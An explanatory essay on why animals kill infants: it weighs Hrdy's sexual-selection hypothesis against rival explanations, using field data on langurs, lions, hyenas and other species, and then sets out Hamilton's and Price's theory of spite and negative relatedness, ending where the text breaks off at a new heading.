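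Moore's criticism of Hrdy's side is harder to answer. In the right kind of troop, a simple tendency such as hostility towards strange males could reliably produce behaviour that benefits the male, even if natural selection had not favoured infanticide itself.

Bartlett, Sussman and Cheverud made the related argument in 1993 that infants died as a by-product of general aggression between males, and they complained that researchers had directly observed very few killings. Hrdy and Hausfater, in *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide*, had conceded that the early reports on langurs were sketchy. According to van Schaik and Janson in *Infanticide by males*, both sides agreed that infanticide is far more frequent shortly after a new male replaces the top breeder. But most of the fighting also happens then, so the timing alone doesn't show whether infanticide is a strategy or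 a by-product of aggression.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2011) defended a version of the accident view in *Female Resistance to Invading Males Increases Infanticide in Langurs*, a study of snub-nosed monkeys in China. In the one killing they describe from the wild, a new male seized an eight-month-old infant. He dropped it when several females jumped on him, then wounded it as he tried to grab it again. The researchers concluded that the male was trying to monopolise the mother and that her resistance led to the infant's death.

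They also describe a captive mother who avoided a newly introduced male until keepers took her infant away for a medical check. She solicited him 33 minutes later. The male left the infant alone when it came back, but he was its father, so Hrdy's hypothesis also predicts that he would not harm it. In the wild case, the mother solicited the new male less than two hours after her infant died. He may not have intended the death, but he still gained sexual access from it, and selection depends on that gain.

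### The attackers at Ramnagar

The forest near Ramnagar, in southern Nepal, was a good place to test the crowding explanation because it had only about 26 langurs per square kilometre and nobody fed them, although local people cut trees and grazed cattle there. It was also a difficult case for Hrdy's hypothesis. Most groups had several males, so a killer would have to share access to the mother. The langurs also bred seasonally, so a mother who lost her infant might have to wait months before she could conceive. Hrdy and Hausfater had predicted that infanticide of this kind would be rare in seasonal breeders.

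Between August 1990 and April 1996, 21 observers spent 37,291 hours with the monkeys. Borries reports that they saw 25 attacks on 11 infants by seven adult males, and that one attack was fatal. She inferred another ten attacks or killings from wounds, disappearances and the behaviour of the group.

The attackers' histories fit the first prediction. In 32 of the 35 cases, the male belonged to the infant's group. He had joined after the infant's birth in 24 of these cases and while the mother was pregnant in the other eight. No attacker had been in the group when the mother conceived. The eight pregnancy cases also show that Chapman and Hausfater's assumption about unborn infants did not always hold, because some mothers whose infants were attacked were already pregnant when the males arrived.

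The fatal attack looked deliberate. On 29 October 1995, two males attacked an 18-month-old female three times in 17 minutes. The only male in the group who could have been her father repeatedly chased them off, and several females helped him. One attacker climbed back to her each time, and finally jumped on her, fell with her to the ground and carried her away. She died of her injuries about an hour and a half later.

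This infant was the target of 11 of the 25 witnessed attacks. Her mother had broken an arm months earlier and could hardly keep up with the group, and the infant was undersized and had lost an eye. Males seem to have targeted vulnerable infants, which makes sense if they were trying to limit their own risk. But because so many of the attacks were on one infant, the 25 attacks provide much less evidence than 25 independent cases would.

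Of 52 infants with complete records, 26 died before the age of two, and Borries attributed eight of those deaths (30.8%) to infanticide by males. Observers saw only one of these eight killings. In one large group, she attributed five of eight deaths (62.5%) to males. Infants with a new male in their group died more often than the others (21 of 37, against 5 of 15), but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.22).

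The shortage of eyewitness accounts is therefore still a problem for the mortality figures, but it is weaker evidence that infanticide is unimportant. The observers saw only one case of predation in the same period, and few people would conclude from this that predators do not matter to langurs.

The second prediction held despite the breeding season, because mothers whose infants survived usually waited more than a year before giving birth again.

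| What happened to the infant | Average time between its birth and the next |
|---|---|
| Died before its first mating season was well under way | 1.2 years |
| Died before the same point in its second season | 2.0 years |
| Died before the same point in its third season | 2.4 years |
| Survived its third season | 2.8 years |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically significant, but the trend is clear. Across 19 infants that died before the age of two, the earlier the death, the earlier the mother's next birth tended to be. These figures include deaths from all causes. Males had presumably killed the infants of eight mothers, five of whom gave birth again, after an average interval of 1.8 years.

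The third prediction was harder to test by observation. In 29 of the 35 cases, the attacker was still in the mother's group in the next mating season. In three more, the mother had died or disappeared. All the attackers who remained held one of the top three ranks by then, and high-ranking males mated most often. But several males were mating, so this did not prove who the father was.

In 1999, Borries and her colleagues published DNA tests from Ramnagar, which Hrdy told Sridhar were the first genetic evidence on the question in langurs. The attacker was not the father in any of the 16 cases of attempted or successful infanticide for which they had samples from both the male and the infant. When mothers whose infants had presumably been killed by males gave birth again, the presumed killer was the likely father in all four births.

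The 16 exclusions are fairly strong evidence that males do not attack infants at random. In a group of four males with equal numbers of offspring, an attacker picked at random would be the father a quarter of the time, and the chance of no fathers in 16 independent cases would be about 1%. The evidence would be weaker if some of the cases involved the same males or infants. The four births are weaker evidence because there are so few of them and a dominant newcomer might well have fathered the next infant anyway. Killing gains him an earlier birth, so the paternity results need to be read together with the intervals.

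### Evidence from other langurs

White-headed langurs in southern China usually live in one-male groups, so a male that takes over a group is much more likely to father the next infant. *Male takeover, infanticide, and female countertactics in white-headed leaf monkeys (Trachypithecus leucocephalus)* (Zhao, Borries and Pan, 2011) reports more than a decade of observations. Six infants disappeared after the five takeovers with detailed records. Four of the mothers gave birth again, on average 10.5 months after their loss.

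In stable groups, mothers whose infants survived gave birth about every 24.5 months. This interval is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because it starts from a birth rather than an infant's death. But the missing infants were about four months old on average, so their mothers would normally have given birth again about 20 months later. Killing an infant would therefore have brought its mother's next birth forward by about ten months.

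Six of the 11 infants that went through a takeover in their first year died, compared with 8 of 111 in stable groups. Nobody saw any of the six deaths, though observers saw new males stalk or attack infants. All six young infants whose mothers left with the old male survived, while all three that stayed with a new male disappeared within two weeks. This difference is hard to explain by crowding or by the general upheaval of a takeover, which both groups of infants experienced.

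Males in this population held their groups for 54.5 months on average, easily long enough to benefit from an earlier birth. Individual tenures ranged from 34 to 73 months, which spans two of the peaks and two of the troughs in Chapman and Hausfater's model, so even good data on average tenure would not test the model precisely.

*Male Infanticide in the Northern Purple-Faced Langur (Semnopithecus vetulus Philbricki)* (Salmi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) documents the first confirmed infanticide in a Sri Lankan subspecies. After a new male took over a group with three infants, all three were attacked within two months. Two died of their wounds and the third disappeared. Salmi and colleagues think the case fits Hrdy's hypothesis, but it is a single takeover, and they say genetic tests of the victims and later infants are needed to settle the question.

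### What the hypothesis leaves unexplained

Daly and Perry write that no serious controversy remains about whether the hypothesis applies to various species. For langurs, they seem right about the benefit to the male. A male who kills a young infant soon after joining a group is very unlikely to be killing his own, and its mother will probably breed sooner as a result. Observations at Ramnagar showed that infanticide can occur without crowding. Christian Vogel, a German primatologist who had rejected Hrdy's account, came to defend it vigorously after his students and Indian colleagues collected more data.

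In one set of observations at Jodhpur, in north-west India, only seven of 12 killings matched the hypothesis. The other five victims were more than eight months old, and the oldest was four years old, well too old for its death to have made its mother fertile again sooner. Another study there found that killings shortened the interval between births by only 2.1 months.

It is also unclear whether selection has favoured infanticide itself, which would require differences in the behaviour to be partly inherited. Hrdy told Sridhar that by 1980 there was evidence of such inheritance in rodents, but the langur studies show only that infanticide benefits the male, not that the tendency is inherited. Moore's alternative, a general hostility to strangers that happens to benefit the male, predicts much the same pattern of paternity and birth intervals. The best evidence against Moore's explanation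 is how deliberately some males behave. At Mount Abu, Hrdy saw one male stalk a mother and infant for days before he seized the infant, which is hard to explain as hostility towards other males.

The killer may also benefit from the rival's loss itself. Enstam (2002), in *Male Demography, Female Mating Behavior, and Infanticide in Wild Patas Monkeys*, notes that infanticide is a form of competition between males even in species where it does not shorten the interval between births. For langurs, the gain from a rival's loss is probably small. If a female can produce an infant every 22 months, even the 2.1 months saved at Jodhpur are worth about a tenth of an infant to the male who fathers her next one. In the earlier example of 500 equal males, a rival's loss of one infant is worth about a fiftieth as much. The two gains would be similar only if the killer competed with about ten other males.

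The choice of victims at Ramnagar also suggests that a male gains by making the mother able to conceive sooner. Of the 13 mothers whose sexual behaviour the observers knew well, 12 had shown little or none before the attack, so their infants were probably still delaying the next conception. The males targeted ten females and eight males, whereas they would be expected to favour male victims if they were mainly removing future rivals of their own sons.

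Three attacks at Ramnagar are harder to explain, because the attackers came from neighbouring groups and were not living with the mothers in the next mating season. In species where females change groups, such an attack might persuade a mother to move, but only two of more than 100 females at Ramnagar did, so these males had little chance of fathering the next infant. All three victims survived, so the males may have made poor choices, or they may have stood to gain from a neighbour's loss.

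## Do male lions kill cubs to gain offspring or to deprive rivals of them?

Male langurs looked to gain much more from the mother breeding sooner than from the rival's loss, but estimates of the time saved varied widely. We can estimate the gains better for lions, because zoologists have measured how long males keep a pride and how long its cubs stay vulnerable.

A pride is a group of mostly related females and their cubs. On the African savanna, a coalition of males typically defends one or more prides until rivals oust it. The new males then promptly kill or drive away any cubs they can find, according to Inside Science's *Why Forest-Dwelling Lionesses Seek Many Mates*. Infanticide causes 27% of lion cub deaths, according to a figure cited in a study of gorillas, *Infant Mortality Risk and Paternity Certainty Are Associated with Postnatal Maternal Behavior*.

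Craig Packer and Anne Pusey, who studied lions in Tanzania for many years, found that a coalition of males holds a pride for 24 months on average. A takeover endangers cubs until they are at least nine months old. If a mother's cubs survive, she does not mate again until they are at least 18 months old, and surviving litters are born 24 months apart on average. If she loses her cubs, she resumes mating within days or weeks, with whichever males then hold the pride.

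Females that lose cubs younger than four months in a takeover still take about 4.4 months to conceive again. In *Adaptations of female lions to infanticide by incoming males* (1983), Packer and Pusey describe females in this period as unusually active sexually, starting more matings and seeking more partners. This seems to draw rival coalitions into competing for the pride, and larger coalitions tend to win. A mother needs more than two years of protection to rear her cubs, and only a large coalition is likely to last that long, so a few infertile months could well benefit her, although they certainly delay the male's reproduction.

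### One male's two years

Suppose a male takes over a pride in which a female has three-month-old cubs. (He usually has partners, but treating the coalition as one animal is simpler.) A lion pregnancy lasts about three and a half months. The averages give the following dates, counted from the takeover.

| | He spares the cubs | He kills the cubs |
|---|---|---|
| The mother conceives his litter | Month 17.5 | Month 4.4 |
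| His litter is born | Month 21 | Month 8 |
| His litter reaches nine months of age | Month 30 | Month 17 |
| Age of his litter when he is ousted in month 24 | 3 months | 16 months |

The male fathers one litter with this female whether or not he kills her cubs, but killing them lets him father it sooner. If he spares them, his own litter will be three months old when the next coalition arrives, and the new males will probably kill it. If he kills them, his litter will be well past nine months old by then and likely to survive.

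If a male lion's tenure lasts between 17 and 30 months, he raises one litter if he killed the cubs he found and none if he spared them. With a shorter tenure he loses his litter either way, and with a tenure of 30 to 41 months he raises one litter either way. Killing gives him an extra litter again between 41 and 54 months, because his second litter is safe from month 41 if he killed and only from month 54 if he didn't. In Chapman and Hausfater's langur model, killing left a male worse off at some lengths of tenure, because successors spared unborn infants. If incoming lions also kill the cubs born soon after they arrive, killing never reduces the number of litters a male raises.

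*Retaliatory killing negatively affects African lion (Panthera leo) male coalitions* reports that in the Tarangire-Manyara area of Tanzania, pairs of males near the edge of protected land held prides for less than 12 months on average, because people hunted them or killed them in retaliation. At that average, a male who kills cubs on arrival has a litter of his own that is at most about four months old when he loses the pride, so the killing gains him nothing. Each early replacement also exposes the pride to more infanticide.

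The timeline exaggerates the benefit by assuming that the spared cubs would live. Many cubs die of other causes, and their mothers can then mate again. Packer and Pusey therefore looked at all mothers in prides without a takeover, including those whose cubs had died. The median gap between giving birth and mating again was 11.3 months, and conception followed about a month later. Subtracting the 4.4 months gives their estimate that killing small cubs lets a male father his own about eight months sooner. That subtraction is exact only for newborns. For three-month-old cubs, the time gained is between about five months and the 13 in the timeline.

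### What the other father's loss adds

Killing a litter of small cubs gains the male eight months of the mother's time. That is a third of the usual interval between surviving litters, so it is worth roughly a third of a litter to him. If success is relative, the loss to the cubs' father is also worth 1/(*N* − 1) of a litter to the killer, by the share formula, when *N* equal competitors are breeding. Here *N* is the number of coalitions, because males in a coalition share a pride's litters among themselves.

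| Coalitions competing | Gain from the mother's time | Gain from the rival's loss | Rival's loss as a share of the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 litters | 0.33 litters | 50% |
| 10 | 0.33 litters | 0.11 litters | 25% |
| 50 | 0.33 litters | 0.02 litters | 6% |
| 500 | 0.33 litters | 0.002 litters | 0.6% |

This treats the dead cubs and the killer's future cubs as equally likely to grow up. Cubs that have survived three months probably have a better chance than cubs not yet conceived, so the rival's loss should be a slightly larger share of the total. But that share is smaller for a male whose tenure ends between months 17 and 30. Killing can give him a safe litter instead of a doomed one, so the mother's time is worth up to a whole litter. With ten coalitions, the rival's loss is then only a tenth of the total.

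Comparison with other males therefore barely matters in a large population such as the Serengeti's, but it matters more in a small, closed one. *Top down population regulation of a top predator* (Kissui, 2004) describes the lions of Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater, which have had virtually no immigration. If only ten coalitions were breeding there, one coalition's loss of a litter would be worth about a ninth of a litter to each of the others. That might justify a small risk, but it is only a third of what the mother's time is worth.

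Had the dead cubs lived, they would probably not often have threatened the killer himself, since a male cub takes years to become a contender and the average coalition is gone within two years. The killer's sons are more likely to benefit from the deaths. Pusey and Packer (1987), in *The evolution of sex-biased dispersal in lions*, found that all males leave the pride they were born in, and that larger coalitions are more likely than small ones to win an adjacent pride. Competition is therefore more local than a count of the whole population suggests, and the bottom row of the table may be too low for a male whose sons settle nearby.

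Killing cubs might also leave more food for the killer's own cubs. The zoologist Brian Bertram found that older cubs lowered the survival of younger ones in the same cohort, although Packer and Pusey could not confirm such an effect between successive cohorts. Any such gain would come from a freed resource, because the food would go to the pride and not to every lion in the population.

### How a male after the lead would behave

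A male lion who killed cubs only to reduce his rivals' offspring would do better to target older cubs. A 16-month-old is more likely than a newborn to reach adulthood, so its death reduces its father's expected number of surviving offspring more. A male who kills to mate with the mother sooner gains little by killing a 16-month-old, because she will be ready to mate in about two months anyway. Takeovers mainly endanger cubs younger than about nine months, which fits the mating explanation. But older cubs are also better at escaping, which weakens this evidence.

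Eviction is a better clue to why males kill cubs. Incoming males drive out many of the young females who leave their birth prides. Pusey and Packer found that these females leave together and form a new pride, usually in partly familiar territory, so the previous male's daughters can still breed nearby. A male trying to reduce the number of descendants his predecessor left would have good reason to do more than evict them.

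A male that killed cubs to deprive rivals of offspring would also kill them in prides he had no hope of taking over. Serengeti males seem to attack their neighbours, but the evidence concerns adult females, not cubs. *Group territoriality and the benefits of sociality in the African lion* (2009) covers 46 prides over 38 years. Females died and were wounded more often where they had more male neighbours, and the researchers suggest that males may be using lethal aggression "to tip the balance of power in favour of their prides".

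Lions come closest to competing for relative success in conflicts between neighbouring prides. Larger prides were better at holding disputed ground, so a pride's size relative to its few neighbours matters, and weakening one of them brings a considerable advantage. But the pride still gains a resource, since winning prides got better territory and neighbours lowered females' survival and breeding success. The researchers also inferred the males' role from patterns of death and injury, which do not show why the males attacked.

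### Where infanticide occurs among mammals

*The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies* (Lukas and Huchard, 2014) compared 260 species. In 119 of them, observers had clearly identified an adult male killing an infant in the wild. In the other 141, nobody had seen this during more than three breeding seasons of study.

| Type of species | Number of species | Share with infanticide by males |
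|---|---|---|
| Females give birth about once a year | 134 | 28% |
| Females give birth at other intervals | 97 | 76% |
| Males and females live in stable groups | 112 | 66% |
| Adults live alone | 78 | 40% |
| Females live in groups without males | 31 | 23% |
| Adults live in pairs | 39 | 18% |

How often females breed helps separate the two explanations fairly well. A female who breeds once a year usually can't conceive until the next season, when she would have been ready even if her infant had lived. Killing the infant therefore saves the killer little or no time, but its father loses just as much as he would in any other species. If males killed to set rivals back, the breeding interval should make little difference to whether they kill. Lukas and Huchard group species that breed in a fixed season but less than once a year with the non-annual breeders, because a mother who loses her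 infant can then breed a whole year sooner, as some langurs at Ramnagar seem to have done. Even with those species excluded, males kill infants in nearly 40 annual breeders, and saving time does not obviously explain why.

The length of a male's dominance also suggests that males kill infants to make the mother available sooner. In species with infanticide, a male stays dominant for about two birth intervals, compared with four in species without it. A male who expects to stay dominant for longer can wait for the mother to breed again, whereas he would benefit just as much from a rival's loss however long he stayed. African lions have less time than most, since their average tenure and birth interval are both 24 months. But the figure of four comes from only six species.

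Infanticide is more common where a few males do most of the breeding, but this finding is harder to interpret because both explanations predict it. In species with infanticide, the top male typically fathers 67% of the offspring and groups have 2.5 females per male, compared with 35% and 1.3 in species without it. A male who does most of the breeding is very likely to father the next infant of a mother whose infant he kills, as Hrdy's hypothesis requires. He also has fewer successful competitors, so he gains more from each one's loss.

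Some of the 141 species may be recorded as free of infanticide only because nobody watched them for long enough. Researchers in Kenya have watched spotted hyenas for 30 years, in more than 150,000 observation sessions, yet Brown, Pioon and colleagues (2021), in *Infanticide by Females Is a Leading Source of Juvenile Mortality*, could identify only 21 infanticides. They estimate that infanticide actually killed one in ten of all hyenas born. Observers probably miss it most often in solitary animals, which are harder to follow, so the difference in infanticide between solitary and group-living species may be smaller than it appears.

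For brown bears, which are solitary, *Hunting promotes sexual conflict in brown bears* gives average cub survival within litters as 94.5% before the mating season, 63.2% during it and 94.9% after it. Of the 79 litters that lost cubs during the mating season, 60 lost all of them. We would expect this if males kill to make mothers available for mating, since a mother with one cub left is still raising a litter. A male who gained from each rival cub's death would have no reason to stop when the season ended. However, the timing may reflect males meeting more mothers while searching for mates, and whole litters may die because an attacker who catches one cub can easily catch its siblings.

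Chimpanzees allow a more direct test, because some primatologists have proposed that males kill male infants to remove future competitors for mates. Lowe, Hobaiter and colleagues (2019), in *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees*, analysed 33 attacks on 30 infants over 24 years in one community in Uganda's Budongo Forest. In most attacks with known perpetrators, all the attackers were male. Two-thirds of the victims of known age were less than a week old, so their survival would likely have delayed their mothers' next conception by years. Lowe and colleagues found no evidence that the males were eliminating future rivals.

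Records from other sites are less clear. Of the victims there, 19 were male and seven female, a split that would occur only about 3% of the time if both sexes were equally at risk. But observers did not know the attackers' sex in more than half of those cases, and only six infants of known sex (five males and one female) died in attacks by males alone. Another objection to the idea is that chimpanzee communities face pressure on their territory from neighbouring ones, so a male who kills his community's sons weakens his own side.

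### Cubs with several possible fathers

Both explanations predict that a male will spare cubs that may be his own, and females can exploit this. In India's Gir forests, home of the last wild Asiatic lions, females and males live in separate groups, and the ranges of rival male coalitions overlap. Chakrabarti and Jhala (2019), in *Battle of the sexes*, monitored 70 adults and found that lionesses mated with several rival coalitions before conceiving. These coalitions were hostile to one another but tolerated the same litters, and cubs died only when new males arrived in the area.

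The earlier estimates show why this could work. Suppose killing a litter would gain a male a third of a litter if he were certain to father the next one. If there is a one-in-three chance that he fathered the present cubs, he would lose as much as he gained, on average. Now suppose that three coalitions each have a one-in-three chance of fathering the present litter and the same chance of fathering the next. A coalition that killed the cubs would still lose a third of a litter on average, but would gain only a ninth. A newcomer who has never met the mother can't have fathered her cubs, so he has no such reason to spare them.

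The Gir evidence fits this well. *Battle of the sexes* (Chakrabarti and Jhala, 2020), a later report on the same lions, adds 81 encounters between males and cubs and describes the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar males. *How Asiatic lionesses shield their cubs from killer males* (Currin, 2019) reports that no lioness lost cubs to a coalition whose members she had mated with. One lioness who had mated with every coalition in her territory kept all her cubs until 2017, when a new coalition arrived and killed them along with the pride's other young. Packer pointed out that the evidence leaves open whether the rival coalitions were brothers or cousins, which would have given them another reason to spare the cubs.

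Evidence from other mammals suggests that the defence is widespread. Males tend to have large testes in species where females mate with many males, because producing more sperm improves a male's chance of fertilising the eggs. Lukas and Huchard found that testes grew larger after infanticide evolved in a lineage, and that infanticide tended to disappear where testes had become large. This order makes it more plausible that female promiscuity was a response to infanticide than that it came first. In wild house mice, according to *Socially mediated polyandry*, young in nests with several fathers survived better than those in nests with one. The researchers attribute this to males sparing young that might be theirs, which assumes that infanticide caused the additional deaths in single-father nests.

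In some rodents and primates, a female loses her pregnancy after exposure to a new male, even if he never attacks her. Smit (2025), in *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion*, notes that this gives the male much the same benefit as infanticide, while the female avoids investing in young he might later kill.

### Killing only when the mother is there

The explanation does not depend on nursing or any other trait peculiar to mammals. Nakano and Aoki (2026), in *The Benefit of Maternal Care and Infanticide by Males as Reproductive Strategies*, tested it in *Caprella kominatoensis*, a small marine crustacean. Females can mate only right after moulting, and they delay moulting while caring for young.

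Nakano and Aoki kept broods of about 30 juveniles for 30 days. Five broods were with their mother, five with an adult male, and five with both. The juveniles survived well with either adult alone. When both adults were present, significantly fewer survived, and observers twice saw a male eating live juveniles. In a related experiment, females without their young laid new eggs after eight days on average. Of five females who kept their young and lived with a male, only one produced a new brood within the 30 days.

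Males left the unguarded juveniles alone, although these were an ideal target for a male trying to reduce his rivals' offspring, since no mother was there to fight him off. Hunger alone doesn't explain the killing either. This evidence separates the two gains more clearly than that from any of the other species, but it comes from a handful of broods in small containers. The mothers also fought the males, which might have provoked the attacks. Putting a male and a brood with a female who did not defend it would help to settle this. The killing also did not clearly get the mothers to breed again, since four of the five had not done so by the end of the study. Nakano and Aoki think the males rarely killed enough of a brood to end the mother's care.

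They also point to the giant water bug *Lethocerus deyrollei*, in which fathers guard the eggs. Females destroy egg masses, and the guarding males then accept new mates. Which sex kills depends on which sex provides the care that the killer can gain for its own young.

### When females kill

Female mammals also kill infants, but they can't father the mother's next litter as a male lion can. They are therefore good cases in which to look for killing that benefits the killer by leaving rivals with fewer offspring. Observers have recorded infanticide by females in 89 of 289 mammal species, according to *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog*.

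*The evolution of infanticide by females in mammals* (Lukas and Huchard, 2019) found infanticide by females where other females' young limited the killer's access to something her own young needed. The Max Planck Society's *Infanticide by mammalian mothers* (2019) describes several such settings. A territorial female may kill a neighbour's young to drive her away and take over her space, as Belding's ground squirrels do. On crowded breeding grounds, a mother may kill pups that would steal her milk. Where group members help to raise one another's young, killing some infants leaves more help for the rest. These killings all free a resource, but in stable groups females may instead be competing for social rank, which one family can gain only if another loses it.

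Spotted hyenas are the best-studied case. They live in clans of several families of related females. Daughters inherit their mothers' rank, and relatives back each other in fights, so larger families can more easily keep or improve their position. The killer was an adult female in all ten infanticides where it was identified. Other hyenas sometimes helped. In one case, the highest-ranking female killed a cub while her grown offspring chased away its mother. Many deaths were unexplained, so Brown and colleagues used the victims' ages to assign likely causes. They estimated that infanticide accounts for 24% of deaths in the first year, about as many as lions cause.

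Brown and colleagues considered four explanations for infanticide. Males never killed young, which counts against the idea that killers gain matings. Infanticide was no more closely linked to scarce prey or a crowded den than other causes of death were. Killers ranked higher on average than their victims' mothers, so Brown and colleagues favour the explanation that families compete for status.

That is the most plausible of the four, though there is little evidence for it. High-ranking females may kill more often simply because nobody can stop them. If they were protecting their rank, they would probably target the families most likely to overtake them, but the victims' mothers were of all ranks. They would probably also kill more females than males, since daughters stay in the clan and sons leave. Five of the nine victims of known sex were female, but nine is too few to tell whether females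 are killed more often.

Lukas and Huchard found that females living with close relatives were as likely to kill infants as those living with unrelated females, and they describe grandmothers killing their grandchildren. One of the Kenyan hyenas called her full sister's two cubs out of the den with friendly groans, then killed both. Brown and colleagues do not regard this as typical, and killing a sister's cubs does not obviously strengthen a family. By Hamilton's accounting, the deaths reduced her inclusive fitness as much as losing one cub of her own, if both would have grown up. A female hyena rears only about two young to adulthood in her life, so she would have had to gain the equivalent of about half her lifetime's offspring to offset the loss.

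## How can natural selection favour harm that costs the one who does it?

Male langurs and lions that kill infants probably have more surviving offspring as a result, so selection can favour the killing as ordinary selfishness. Hamilton considered a harder case in *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model* (1970). He thought biologists had neglected the question of whether harm to rivals is always a side effect of an animal getting something for itself, or whether it could "ever be adaptive in itself". To make the question testable, he asked whether an animal would ever harm itself to harm another more, and he called such behaviour spite.

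Hamilton's 1964 theory had seemed to rule out harm that costs the one who does it. A harmful act has a negative *B*, so under Hamilton's rule *RB* can exceed a positive cost only if *R*, the relatedness between the two animals, is also negative. But biologists usually thought of relatedness as the probability that two animals had inherited the same gene from a common ancestor, and a probability cannot be negative.

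### What Price changed

George Price was an American chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb project and later for IBM. He moved to London in 1967, in his forties, to study evolution. As Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, explains, Price found a new way to write down the effect of selection. In its simplest form it is

average fitness × change in the average trait = covariance of fitness and trait

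The covariance is positive if animals with more of the trait tend to have more surviving offspring, and negative if they tend to have fewer. Ancestry is not a term in the equation. A gene for a social behaviour spreads if its carriers do better than average for any reason, including what other animals do to them. Its spread therefore depends on the statistical association between the genes of the animals that act and the genes of those they affect. A positive association usually comes from shared ancestry, but the association can also be negative.

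Hamilton rebuilt his theory on Price's equation in the 1970 paper. He concluded that selection can favour spite when relatedness is negative, and noted that Price had reached the same conclusion independently.

Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, use a formula for relatedness that makes the negative values easy to see:

*R* = (frequency of the gene in recipients − frequency in the population) ÷ (frequency in actors − frequency in the population)

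Suppose every actor carries a certain gene, and so does 20% of the population. If 60% of the recipients carry it, *R* is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. If 20% of them do, they match the population average and *R* is zero. If none of them do, *R* is −0.25. If the gene then spreads to 80% of the population, *R* for recipients without it falls to −4, because they are now much less like the actor than the average animal is.

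Recipients who never carry the actor's gene are a special case, but a gene could in principle pick them out. Biologists call a gene a "greenbeard" if it gives its carriers a visible mark, such as a green beard, and also makes them treat other animals according to whether they have it. A spiteful greenbeard would attack animals without the mark. Hamilton showed in 1971 that such a gene spreads only if its frequency in the population is already above

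cost to the actor ÷ (cost to the actor + loss to the victim)

If the actor loses one offspring and the victim loses three, a gene for this behaviour can spread only if more than a quarter of the population already carries it. This is a serious obstacle, since every new gene starts out rare. While it is rare, nearly all the animals that benefit from the victim's loss are non-carriers like the victim.

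Frank describes a possible natural case in flour beetles. If a mother carries one copy of a gene called *Medea*, all of her offspring that do not inherit it die. The deaths may leave more food for the survivors, so that more carriers grow up. Frank calls the gene selfish in this case. If nothing replaces the dead offspring, the number of *Medea* copies stays the same, but their share of the next generation rises because there are fewer copies of the alternative gene. Frank calls this second case spite.

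### Who takes the victim's place?

Negative relatedness is less mysterious once one follows what happens to the victim's losses. Patel and colleagues did this by dividing the population into three parties: the actor, the victims it harms, and the unharmed animals that benefit because they now face less competition. If the population stays the same size, every place that the actor and the victims lose goes to the beneficiaries. The three effects on fitness therefore add up to zero:

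−*C* + *B*₁ + *B*₂ = 0

Here *C* is the actor's loss, *B*₁ is the effect on the victims (a negative number) and *B*₂ is the effect on the beneficiaries. Let *Q*₁ be the actor's genetic similarity to the victims, meaning the probability that they share identical genes, and *Q*₂ its similarity to the beneficiaries. Selection favours the harm if the effects, weighted by similarity to the actor, add up to more than zero:

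−*C* + *B*₁*Q*₁ + *B*₂*Q*₂ > 0

Since *B*₂ equals *C* − *B*₁, this becomes

−*C*(1 − *Q*₂) + *B*₁(*Q*₁ − *Q*₂) > 0

and dividing by 1 − *Q*₂ gives Hamilton's rule, −*C* + *RB*₁ > 0, with

*R* = (*Q*₁ − *Q*₂) ÷ (1 − *Q*₂)

Suppose an animal has a similarity of 0.25 to its victims and 0.5 to the beneficiaries. Then *R* is −0.25 ÷ 0.5, or −0.5, and selection favours the harm if the victims lose more than twice as much as the actor. If the actor gives up one offspring and the victims lose three, the beneficiaries gain four. Their gains count for 4 × 0.5 = 2. The actor's loss counts for 1 and the victims' losses count for 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the net effect is +0.25. If the victims lose two, the gains and losses cancel.

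These victims could be the actor's half-siblings. They are relatives by the ordinary measure, and an animal might well help them if the alternative were helping strangers. Their relatedness is negative here only because the animals that replace them are even closer relatives. In the table, the victims stay the same and the beneficiaries change.

| Similarity to victims | Similarity to beneficiaries | *R* | Victims' loss needed per offspring the actor gives up |
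|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | +0.17 | No loss is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | No loss is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | More than 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −2 | More than 0.5 |

In the last row, selection can favour an act that costs the actor more than it costs the victims. This would be impossible if *R* were a probability. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* points out that a value between zero and one rules out any behaviour whose cost exceeds its effect on the recipient. Selection can favour such an act here because the beneficiaries also take the places the actor gives up. When they are very similar to the actor, it loses little by losing its places to them.

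The second row matters most for the theory. An animal that harms others at random is, on average, just as similar to its victims as to the animals that benefit. *Q*₁ then equals *Q*₂, relatedness is zero, and nothing offsets the actor's loss of fitness. Spite therefore requires some way of directing harm at animals less similar to the actor than those that benefit.

Recognising relatives is not always enough for selection to favour harming strangers. Foster and colleagues point out that unrelated animals usually far outnumber identifiable relatives, so a typical stranger is hardly less similar to the actor than the average member of the population is. Suppose an animal has ten full siblings among 1,000 competitors, and the rest are unrelated. If it spares its siblings and attacks a stranger, the average similarity of the beneficiaries is about 0.005, so the stranger would have to lose about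 200 times as much as the attacker loses. With the same ten siblings among only 20 competitors, the stranger would have to lose 2.8 times as much.

### Wilson's third party

The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed another route to spite in 1975. He thought strongly negative relatedness was implausible, so he looked for a third animal that gains from the harm and is closely enough related to the actor to make up for the losses. As Foster and colleagues write the condition, selection favours the act if

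actor's cost + (victim's loss × relatedness to victim) < third party's gain × relatedness to third party

Wilson measured relatedness against the whole population, as is usual, and neither value has to be negative. With the figures from the earlier example, the left side is 1 + 0.75 and the right side is 2, so selection still favours the act. The calculation is the same as before, except that the beneficiaries are listed separately instead of being included in *R*.

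The two versions differ when the third party's gain does not match what the others lose. If an animal kills a rival to free food for its sister, and some of the food rots, the sister might gain three offspring instead of four. The right side would then be 1.5, and selection would not favour the act. Patel and colleagues assume that someone always fills the empty places, so their version does not allow for such waste.

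Many cases fit both descriptions. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, reinterprets several supposed examples of Wilson's version, including worker bees and wasps that eat one another's eggs, as harm to negatively related victims. He measures relatedness against the animals competing for the same resources, which in this case are the young in one colony. The choice between the two versions is then mostly about how the effects are counted, but identifying who gains still matters, because selection stops favouring the act if that gain goes to strangers.

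### A smaller arena

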